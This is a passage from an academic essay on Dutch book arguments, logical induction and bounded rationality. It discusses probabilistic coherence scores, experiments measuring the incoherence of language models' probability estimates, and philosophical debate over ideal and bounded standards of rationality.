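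Konek concludes that a person's exposure to Dutch books is a poor measure of how well their beliefs guide action. A conspiracy theorist and an excellent forecaster may both score 0. The theorem about approaching coherence still holds, and it is useful to someone who knows nothing about the coin. But someone who has evidence should use that evidence to decide which coherent prices to move toward.

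### Bettors who handle a few sentences at a time

Since a score of 0 means coherence, checking whether the score is 0 is NP-complete. Dragonevskiy makes the problem easier by limiting the bettor to k sentences at a time. The bettor's best guaranteed profit never falls as k grows, and it reaches the full score when k equals the length of the list. A list of n sentences contains at most n^k groups of k sentences, and each group has at most 2^k combinations of true and false. For a fixed k, a computer can therefore check every group in polynomial time.

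This assumes that we know which combinations are possible. For arbitrary sentences, even k = 1 can be hard, because checking the price of one long formula can require solving the satisfiability problem. Dragonevskiy avoids this by using only groups that come from simple rules of inference, such as a sentence and its negation.

A bettor who can trade at most k sentences can miss a large incoherence when k is small. Suppose A, B and C are three coins, each showing heads or tails, and the reasoner prices "A differs from B", "B differs from C" and "A differs from C" at 0.90 each. Any two of these sentences can have any combination of truth values, so a bettor who can trade only two of them has no Dutch book. But all three cannot be true, because each coin has only two sides. A bettor with k = 3 can therefore sell the reasoner one share of each for a total of 2.70 and pay out at most 2.

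| | All three coins match | One coin differs from the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the three shares | −2.70 | −2.70 |
| Payout | 0 | 2.00 |
| Her net result | −2.70 | −0.70 |

The bettor is sure to make at least 70 cents on three shares, or about 0.23 per unit staked. For the prices to be coherent, each would have to fall by that amount, to 2/3.

Small faults can also add up over a long argument. Suppose she prices the first sentence of a proof at 0.99, and each step uses one extra premise that she also prices at 0.99. At every step, her price for the conclusion is at most 0.01 below the minimum that her prices for the premises require. Dragonevskiy's bound then guarantees a price of at least 0.79 after ten steps, but it doesn't guarantee any positive price after fifty.

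In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, Kotawala (2026) found a similar fault in systems that divide related questions among several language models. In one case, four specialist models each estimated the chance that a particular sector would produce the largest stock market launch by an American AI startup in 2026. No model knew that the four sectors covered every possibility, and the four probabilities added up to 2.50. A bettor who sold one share in each sector would be sure of $1.50, or 0.375 per unit staked. Kotawala tested four language models on 1,876 groups of related questions, and the share of incoherent groups ranged from 33 to 94 percent. Neither telling the models about the other possibilities nor asking another model to combine the answers solved the problem.

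### Scores of language models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the full score for 15 models, including several versions of Claude and GPT. They showed each model a stock's returns on the previous 60 trading days and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. The model then estimated the probability of each of the 14 combinations of ranges, leaving out none and all. It gave each estimate in a separate session, without seeing its other answers. In one case, a model gave a small fall a probability of 0.4000, a small rise 0.3833, and "one or the other" 0.8167. A bettor who trades a third of a share in each of these events is guaranteed a profit of about 0.011.

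Andrews and Sarkar repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had the lowest average score, 0.0021, of which rounding could account for at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, 0.1994. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models were usually more accurate.

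The incoherence score depended heavily on how Andrews and Sarkar asked the questions. When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 at once, its score fell almost to 0. When they added an irrelevant remark from the user, such as a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent, its score could rise about tenfold. Its score also rose when the questions linked two stocks or several days. In five repetitions, 95 percent of its answers were identical, so random variation was not the main cause of its incoherence.

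Dragonevskiy tested four smaller models with bettors limited to two or three sentences. The 600 groups of sentences included negations, paraphrases and comparisons such as the heights of mountains. Within a single question format, the median scores were low enough to meet Dragonevskiy's own rule for abandoning the project. But the models often gave the same sentence different probabilities in different formats. If a model assigns a sentence 0.80 in a yes-or-no question in Russian and 0.50 in a true-or-false question in English, a bettor can sell half a share at the higher price, buy half a share at the lower one, and keep 15 cents whether or not the sentence is true.

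| Model (billions of parameters) | Median score within one format | Average profit between the two formats |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 0.024 | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 0.0001 | 0.064 |
| SmolLM3 (3) | 0.019 | 0.070 |

The largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but its median scores were 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers. Its low scores within one format are also less impressive than they look, because it gave nearly everything a probability close to 0 or 1, and such probabilities can be coherent even when many of them are wrong.

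### Runs that became coherent but uninformative

Dragonevskiy then trained the smallest Qwen model to resist the bettor. The control runs rewarded only correct answers to factual questions, while the other runs also penalized the model by the profit of the best two-sentence bettor. Over four runs of each kind, the median score on negations averaged 0.331 in the control runs and 0.003 with the penalty.

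Two of the four penalized runs collapsed. The models became coherent by giving answers that no longer tracked the truth, and they did no better than chance on simple chains of reasoning. Dragonevskiy found that some collapsed models gave every sentence a probability of 0.50, so the probabilities of S and not-S always summed to 1. Others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but had little to do with the facts.

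A second experiment added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on sentences whose truth was known. It used ten runs with both penalties and ten control runs. A further set of runs used the accuracy penalty without the bettor.

| | Control | Accuracy penalty only | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score on negations | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Average profit between formats | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

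The accuracy penalty explains part of the improvement on negations, but only the bettor made the models more consistent between formats. This no longer made them less accurate. The models with both penalties answered 84.8 percent of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2 percent in the control runs. Eight of the ten runs met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. With the same settings, one of four runs on the 7-billion-parameter model still collapsed.

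Dragonevskiy had predicted that a model trained against two-sentence bettors would improve only on two-sentence groups. But its average score on three-sentence groups about transitivity also improved, falling from 0.0036 before training to 0.0015.

The accuracy penalty matters because coherence is different from calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives an example. An event happens half the time, and a predictor gives it a probability of 1 whenever it will happen and 0 whenever it won't. But the predictor always gives a probability of 0.50 that the event will not happen. That answer is also calibrated, because the event fails to happen half the time. Yet the two probabilities add up to 1.50 or 0.50, so a bettor can make 0.25 per unit staked every time. A predictor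 can also be coherent on every question but badly calibrated.

Incoherence can still reveal some miscalibration. If every answer to a set of related questions is calibrated, the average answers must be coherent. Kato uses such relations to calculate a minimum calibration error without knowing any outcomes. In tests of four predictors on two data sets, seven of the eight combinations qualified for the main test, and their minimum errors ranged from 0.029 to 0.194. A minimum of 0 would not have meant that a predictor was well calibrated.

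### Today's score and the long run

The score applies to a single day, and a logical inductor can do very badly on it. If it prices φ and not-φ at 0.60 each, it scores at least 0.10. If someone sets all its prices to 0 on day 23, it scores 1.00 that day on any list that contains a tautology. Its limiting prices are coherent, so its score on any fixed, finite list of sentences must approach 0, but the criterion gives no bound on how long this takes.

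The two approaches also treat small gaps differently. Suppose the prices of φ and not-φ add up to 1 + 1/n on day n. The score for this pair is 1/(2n), which soon becomes negligible. But traders in logical induction have no cap on their stakes, so one that doubles its orders every day can exploit this reasoner.

A reasoner can have a low or falling score without learning from experience. The fair-coin reasoner, who still prices the next bit at 0.50 after a million ones, scores 0 every day although she fails the logical induction criterion. Leaving out every world where the next bit is 0 could worsen her score, but then she would have to know the bit before she saw it. The same difficulty arises in mathematics, because a score based only on what people have proved so far does not constrain the price of an unproved theorem. Seidenfeld and colleagues describe a way to learn from computation,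 but the reasoner has to choose to run the computation and decide how to interpret the results.

For the same reason, researchers have to test learning separately from coherence. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) checked language models for Dutch books within one chat and between separate chats, and also compared how the models updated their probabilities with Bayes' rule. The models generally broke the rule but did much better when they could reason at length and run code.

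A score depends on a fixed list of sentences, so scores can rank two reasoners fairly only if both have priced the same sentences. Andrews and Sarkar point out that adding sentences to the list can raise the score but never lower it. Dragonevskiy's models looked nearly coherent until the list included the same sentence in two formats. For the market that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, adding one sufficiently long tautology raises any day's score to 1.00. The logical induction criterion covers every sentence in the language, so it needs no list.

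## Does the weakened argument still show irrationality?

Garrabrant and colleagues prove what follows if no efficient trader exploits a reasoner. No theorem could prove that a reasoner is irrational if such a trader does exploit her. As in the classical argument, that judgment needs further premises, and the logical induction criterion changes nearly all of them.

### What happens to the five premises

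The premise that prices express beliefs holds by definition for a program that outputs prices, but it becomes harder to defend for a person. De Finetti kept the stakes small so that someone's need for money wouldn't distort her prices, whereas a trader that exploits her must be able to win arbitrarily large sums. Measuring the stakes in utility helps only if there is no limit to how badly off she can become, since otherwise the amount of utility she can lose is limited too.

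The package principle now has to cover an endless series of bets, and infinite packages caused Eve's trouble with the apple. However, any finite number of pieces does Eve good, and disaster comes only if she eats infinitely many, whereas an exploiting trader's gains exceed any given sum of money after finitely many bets. Someone who accepts the principle for finite packages therefore has no special reason to object.

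The weakened argument drops the premise that the reasoner loses in every possible world, because a trader's unlimited gains may occur in only some of the plausible worlds. It keeps, in a new form, the premise that the bookmaker knows nothing the reasoner doesn't, and now depends mostly on that premise. The last premise, that anyone open to such a loss is irrational, is still more plausible if the loss only illustrates a fault in the reasoner's valuations, since a trader can exploit her without ever collecting any cash.

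### A finished computation as inside knowledge

Suppose a reasoner has measured two sides of a triangular field and found that they are exactly 57 and 76 meters long and meet at a right angle. She knows Pythagoras's theorem but hasn't done the arithmetic, and she charges 60 cents for a share that pays $1 if the third side is longer than 94 meters. One bookmaker works out that 57² + 76² = 95² and buys a share. Another, who knows no geometry, buys one because he has measured the third side with a tape. Both are certain to make 40 cents. On the classical view, the first bookmaker has exposed her incoherence, while the second has only used inside knowledge.

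Yet the bettor is in the same position with both bookmakers. Each knows something she doesn't because he has done work she hasn't. The best case for the logical induction criterion begins by treating the two bookmakers alike. Losing to a bookmaker with inside knowledge doesn't show that she is irrational, and the result of a computation she hasn't done is a kind of inside knowledge.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe two reasons for being unsure what a computer will output. Its input may depend on a coin toss that nobody saw, or its program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Thinking can settle only the second question, so a defender of the classical view can say that the reasoner has no excuse for not knowing whether the digit is even. But thinking takes time, just as measuring a field does, and she may have too little time for either.

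If both bookmakers have inside knowledge, we can blame her for losing repeatedly to either of them, but not for losing once. Someone who keeps losing to the same bookmaker should eventually suspect that he knows something she doesn't, and change her prices. On this view, she learns to avoid incoherent prices from experience, as she learns that the sun rises every morning. She may still face a sure loss, but there is a limit to how much she can lose in any one way before she learns.

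Garrabrant and colleagues' market has an explicit limit of this kind. A trader with a budget of one dollar can win at most $12 if it comes first on the reasoner's list, and at most $6,144 if it comes tenth. Putting a trader high on the list works like prior knowledge of the pattern it exploits, since the reasoner loses less before she respects that pattern. The classical view assumes she knew the probability axioms all along, which is reasonable if she has enough computing power to apply them.

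The algorithm itself nearly ignores the difference between logical and empirical facts. A theorem prover connected to it supplies only statements such as "sentence 8,517 is false" and "sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true", and the numbers could just as well stand for observations. But the criterion preserves part of the distinction. The reasoner has to learn how "and", "or" and "not" work, whereas the plausible worlds used to value traders' shares respect them from the first day. A trader that sells overpriced pairs of φ and not-φ therefore takes no risk, while a trader that bets on the sunrise has to wait until morning for the bet to be settled.

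In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) describes rationality as doing the best one can with limited resources, as judged from one's own limited perspective. A trader that exploits the reasoner has nearly the same perspective, since it has the same prices and its program runs in polynomial time. The program may still contain a fact she doesn't know, such as the right day to start trading or the rule behind a series of theorems. But if the trader wins forever, she has the evidence she needs to discover this and endless opportunities to use it. She could list the possible programs, track how each would have done against her prices, and learn from the successful ones, as the constructed market does.

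Garrabrant and colleagues also support the criterion without relying on anyone's losses. They collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from good reasoning about logic. They designed their algorithm to have two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that it has ten more, including calibration and self-trust. This is some evidence that the criterion captures part of good reasoning, though the ten are not fully independent, because most describe patterns that a trader could bet on. It would also be attractive for the algorithm to approach certainty about every true claim of the form "all numbers have property F" as it checks more and more numbers, but no computable method that is coherent in the limit can do this.

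### Judging procedures instead of states

Changing a reasoner's prices on finitely many days does not affect whether the reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion, so any finite record of prices could belong to one who does. No single belief, day's prices or human lifetime of prices can therefore violate the criterion. If irrationality is a fault in someone's state of mind, the weakened argument cannot show that anyone is irrational.

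The natural reply is that the criterion applies to the procedure that produces the prices. Suppose two programs both price φ and not-φ at 0.60 each today. One is a logical inductor that has not yet corrected this mistake, and the other is written to use these prices forever. Anyone who reads the second program can see that a trader will exploit it, even before it has lost any money. Only the second program follows a bad procedure, although both set the same prices today.

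Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, credits Herbert Simon, who founded the study of bounded rationality, with the shift from evaluating attitudes to evaluating procedures, and distinguishes two interpretations of it. On Simon's "indirect" interpretation, beliefs inherit their status from the process that produced them, so the inductor's prices of 0.60 are rational. On the "direct" interpretation, which Thorstad adopts, beliefs and processes are judged separately, so the inductor may have a good procedure and bad prices. The direct interpretation fits the example better, because the inductor's prices still value a certain dollar at $1.20, however good its program is.

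Thorstad also explains that one should judge a procedure by many cases, because even a good one can fail once through bad luck. The logical induction criterion is an extreme version of this idea, since it covers infinitely many days.

We cannot always tell from a reasoner's program whether she satisfies the logical induction criterion. For any computer program M, a reasoner could post a logical inductor's prices until M stops, then price φ and not-φ at 0.60 each forever. She would satisfy the criterion if and only if M never stops, and Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

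A more serious problem is that some terrible procedures satisfy the criterion. A reasoner can price every sentence at 0 for a billion years, then switch to a logical inductor's prices, and still pass. The same problem arises with numerical methods. Starting from 1, Newton's method for finding the square root of 2 gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.414216 in its first three steps. We could instead try all the fractions in an arbitrary order and keep the best one so far. Both methods eventually get as close as we like, so a test of the eventual result alone cannot distinguish them.

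The constructed market does better than the criterion requires because it limits each trader's winnings. If the tenth trader on the list never risks more than a dollar and gains 10 cents from each mistake, it can profit from at most 61,440 mistakes. Machine learning theory has many similar results, where the speed of learning depends on the learner's initial weight on the right hypothesis. But the limit applies only to this market and its particular list of traders. Anyone who wants to call slow learners irrational has to decide which patterns a reasoner should learn first.

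Rules for prices at a single time also have a problem. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, start from the judgment that it is irrational to price "it is sunny and windy" above "it is sunny". But a rule that makes a single list of prices respect every obvious entailment also makes it respect long chains of them, much as Skipper and Bjerring found for impossible worlds. Elga and Rayo mention that one can avoid this by giving a person several lists of prices for different situations, or by restricting how a single list changes over time. The logical induction criterion is a restriction of the second kind, so it avoids requiring omniscience partly by not constraining the prices on any individual day.

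### Gains in worlds that may not be real

Suppose a reasoner's deductive process lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic, and her price for "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" approaches 0. Nearly all mathematicians would agree that the sentence is false. But Gödel proved that these axioms cannot prove their own consistency unless they are inconsistent, so the sentence remains true in some plausible worlds forever. A trader can therefore exploit her by buying shares in it as the price falls. If arithmetic is consistent, those shares are worthless and the reasoner keeps the trader's money, but the criterion still counts her as exploited for becoming certain of something true.

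A logical inductor does assign high probability to a weaker form of its axioms' consistency. Its price on day n for "no proof of a contradiction has n symbols or fewer" approaches 1 as n grows, but its price for "no proof of a contradiction exists at any length" does not.

One can defend the verdict by arguing that the trader and the reasoner are equally ignorant. Nothing on the list of proved sentences excludes the worlds where the trader wins, and if the reasoner's price for the inconsistency of arithmetic approaches 0, she will eventually bet against it at any odds, without a proof. However, this defense assumes that the list contains everything she has good reason to believe, and she may have excellent reasons to trust arithmetic that are not proofs from its axioms. She could add its consistency as a new axiom, but the same problem would arise for the enlarged theory. The requirement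 is at least slight, because her price only has to approach some number above 0, which could be as small as one in a trillion.

The objection does not apply to traders that gain without limit in every plausible world. A reasoner who always prices φ and not-φ at 0.60 each loses to such a trader in every plausible world. The charge of irrationality is therefore much stronger against her than against a reasoner whose prices are coherent but never change, because that reasoner loses only in some plausible worlds.

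### Today's bet

Elga and Rayo describe a case in which Watson needs advice at once. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson gives the answer to a hard logic problem within seconds. Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note that Watson could read with a tiny effort. Standard decision theory treats Watson as already certain of the answer, so it implies that he should not bother to read the note.

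The logical induction criterion avoids this absurd result because it allows Watson to be unsure of the answer. But it also allows him to be certain of a wrong answer today and to leave the note unread. He also could not make a logical inductor focus on Moriarty's problem. Garrabrant and colleagues say their algorithm has no obvious way to focus on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. Savage's question about the effort that thinking takes therefore remains open.

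Elga and Rayo's own theory does apply to the present moment. It gives a person a separate coherent list of prices for each kind of situation and says she should maximize expected utility using the list for her current situation. In their example, someone is stuck on a crossword entry that ends in MT, although she knows that "dreamt" is an English word. She has one list for when the word has come to mind and another for when it hasn't. This leaves her open to a simple diachronic book. Using only what she already knows, a bookmaker could buy a share in "some English word ends in MT" from her for 10 cents, mention "dreamt", and sell the share back to her for 99 cents.

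The classical theory also gives little advice about any single price, since a coherent reasoner may price "it will rain tomorrow" at 0.01 or at 0.99. Coherence constrains how today's prices relate to one another, and the logical induction criterion drops that constraint. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) argue that no theory for limited reasoners could tell us at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture. They think the most such a theory can require is that a reasoner learn from a long series of decisions.

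### From beliefs to choices

Their theory extends the pattern of the logical induction criterion from belief to choice. On each day t, an agent faces a finite set of options, chooses one, and states an estimate e_t of its reward. It then receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. In place of traders there are hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option each day and promise a certain reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

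- Its estimates must not be too high on average. In the long run, the average of e_t − r_t must not stay above 0 by any fixed margin.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate on infinitely many days, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. It must test the hypothesis again and again by following its recommendations, and the running total of rewards minus promises on those tests must fall toward minus infinity.

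Suppose that on each day t the agent can take either 40 cents or a bet that pays a dollar if the 2^t-th binary digit of π is 1 and nothing if it is 0. If nobody can predict these digits, the bet is worth 50 cents on average. An agent that always takes the 40 cents and estimates its reward at 40 cents fails the second condition, because one hypothesis recommends the bet every day and promises 49 cents. If the agent tests this hypothesis, it receives a cent more than promised on average, so it never gets grounds for rejecting it.

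The agent must therefore raise its own estimate to at least 0.49 on all but finitely many days. Since its estimates must not be too high on average, it must earn an average of at least 49 cents a day in the long run, so it has to choose the digit on at least 90 percent of days. A hypothesis that promises 0.499 raises that minimum to 99 percent, and so on.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a counterpart to the ban on Dutch books. If a fast program can always find an option with a guaranteed reward, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average guarantee. An agent that can always walk away from a bookmaker with 50 cents will therefore average at least 50 cents a day in the long run. This guarantee is weaker than a ban on unlimited losses. An agent that lost its 50 cents on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would lose $500 in the first million days, and its total losses would grow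 without limit, but its average loss per day would approach 0.

The theory also covers a choice that resembles the sentences χ_n, each of which is true exactly when its own price is below 0.50. One option pays 50 cents. The other pays a dollar if the agent's program chooses the first option in this same problem, and nothing otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know in advance which option it was going to choose, and so would know that the other was better. Such an agent therefore can't always choose the best option. The learning agent only has to discover that the second option pays nothing whenever the agent chooses it, so in the long run it takes the 50 cents nearly every day.

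Oesterheld and colleagues use conditions that depend only on the rewards the agent actually receives. They reject the alternative of taking probabilities from a logical inductor and choosing the option with the highest expected reward, because it requires beliefs about what would happen if the agent chose differently, and such claims are hard to make sense of.

Like the logical induction criterion, these conditions can be met in many different ways. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two agents that meet the conditions can learn to cooperate. They can also come arbitrarily close to any other pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee for itself.

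### The bettors' time limit

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an agent keeps facing real choices and doesn't always expect the maximum reward, it cannot meet their conditions for all hypotheses computable within a given time limit without exceeding that limit itself. The logical induction criterion has the same feature, since a polynomial-time trader can exploit any reasoner who computes her prices in polynomial time. One objection is that someone has to choose the limit. Another is that the agent or reasoner needs more computing time than the hypotheses or traders it is tested against.

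Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time because it is mathematically convenient. Suppose a pattern among theorems takes about n² steps to work out on day n. A reasoner who never learns the pattern fails the test against polynomial-time traders, but she may pass a test that limits traders to a fixed multiple of n steps. We can't determine from the mathematics alone which result shows whether she is rational. The classical argument has a similar problem, because we have to choose which truths must hold in every possible world before we can say which losses are sure.

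The difference in computing power between the reasoner and the bettor strengthens the charge of irrationality in some cases. A reasoner has little excuse for losing forever to a bettor if she had time to work out each of its bets in advance, but she has a much better excuse if the bettor has a faster computer. A reasoner who has only polynomial time is bound to fail against polynomial-time bettors however her program is improved, so it would be unfair to call her irrational for that. A reasonable version of the norm should therefore hold a reasoner responsible only for unlimited losses to bettors somewhat weaker than herself.

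For choices, the difference in computing time between the agent and the bettors can be very small. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent holds an auction each day. Each hypothesis can bid up to the reward it promises, limited by its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. If the hypotheses may take g(t) steps on day t, the agent needs about g(t) × q(t) steps, where q can be any easily computed function that grows without limit, however slowly. For example, if q(t) = log₂(log₂ t), then q is about 4 on day 1,000,000. By contrast, the known algorithm for logical inductors needs far more time than the traders it has to withstand.

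### Ideal and bounded rationality

As Lopez-Wild reports, the philosopher Jennifer Carr objected in 2022 that theories of bounded rationality depend on a choice of limits, such as limits on memory and processing speed, and that no choice is privileged. Such theories usually excuse people for having limited memories but not for implicit bias or delusional reasoning, and Carr thinks this distinction rests only on convention. Carr defends ideal epistemology, which studies what perfectly rational thinkers without computational limits would believe. In ideal epistemology, the fact that nobody can achieve logical omniscience is not an objection to it.

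Thorstad starts from the opposite intuition, that limits on our minds should count in the same way as limits on our bodies. Nobody can require us to lift a five-ton boulder by hand, and it might be irrational to walk from Oxford to London when there is a train. On Lopez-Wild's account, Thorstad answers Carr by appealing to cognitive architecture, the facts about a person's abilities that don't change over time. These include the capacity of her working memory but not the beliefs she currently holds in it. Appealing to architecture would make the bettors' time limit depend on facts about the reasoner, so the standard would vary from one reasoner to another, which Thorstad accepts.

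The two sides may be compatible. Thorstad distinguishes two readings. On the weak reading, ideal and bounded rationality are two compatible kinds of assessment, so a reasoner who prices an unproved theorem at 0.50 falls short of the ideal but may be doing as well as anyone like her could. On the strong reading, which Thorstad prefers, there is only one kind of rationality and it takes our limits into account, so she is not at fault.

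Pettigrew keeps both standards and applies them according to how much effort thinking takes. People may leave a logical question open if answering it would take too much effort, but thinking takes no effort for an agent with unlimited computation and memory. By Good's theorem, such an agent is still required to be logically omniscient. This position doesn't depend on Dutch book arguments, which Pettigrew explicitly says he doesn't endorse. He gives a parallel argument about accuracy. If someone's prices lie outside the convex hull of the worlds she considers possible, some other set of prices is closer to the truth in every one of those worlds.

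Lopez-Wild looks for a standard between the ideal and the bounded. He objects that an ideal standard counts a careful planner and someone who relies on horoscopes as equally irrational, although measures of incoherence could at least rank them. He proposes asking instead what a computer could do with unlimited time and memory. This standard is the same for everyone, and it is consistent with the principle that people are only required to do what they can. Under it, a rule that no computable agent can satisfy is not a requirement for real agents.

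By this standard, real agents are not required to have coherent prices for every sentence of arithmetic, since no algorithm can compute such prices. The logical induction criterion does better, because computable logical inductors exist. But applying Lopez-Wild's proposal to bettors as well does not avoid the choice of a time limit. Traders with no time limit can exploit any computable market for arithmetic, so we still have to choose some weaker class of traders. Carr could object that this choice, too, is only a convention.
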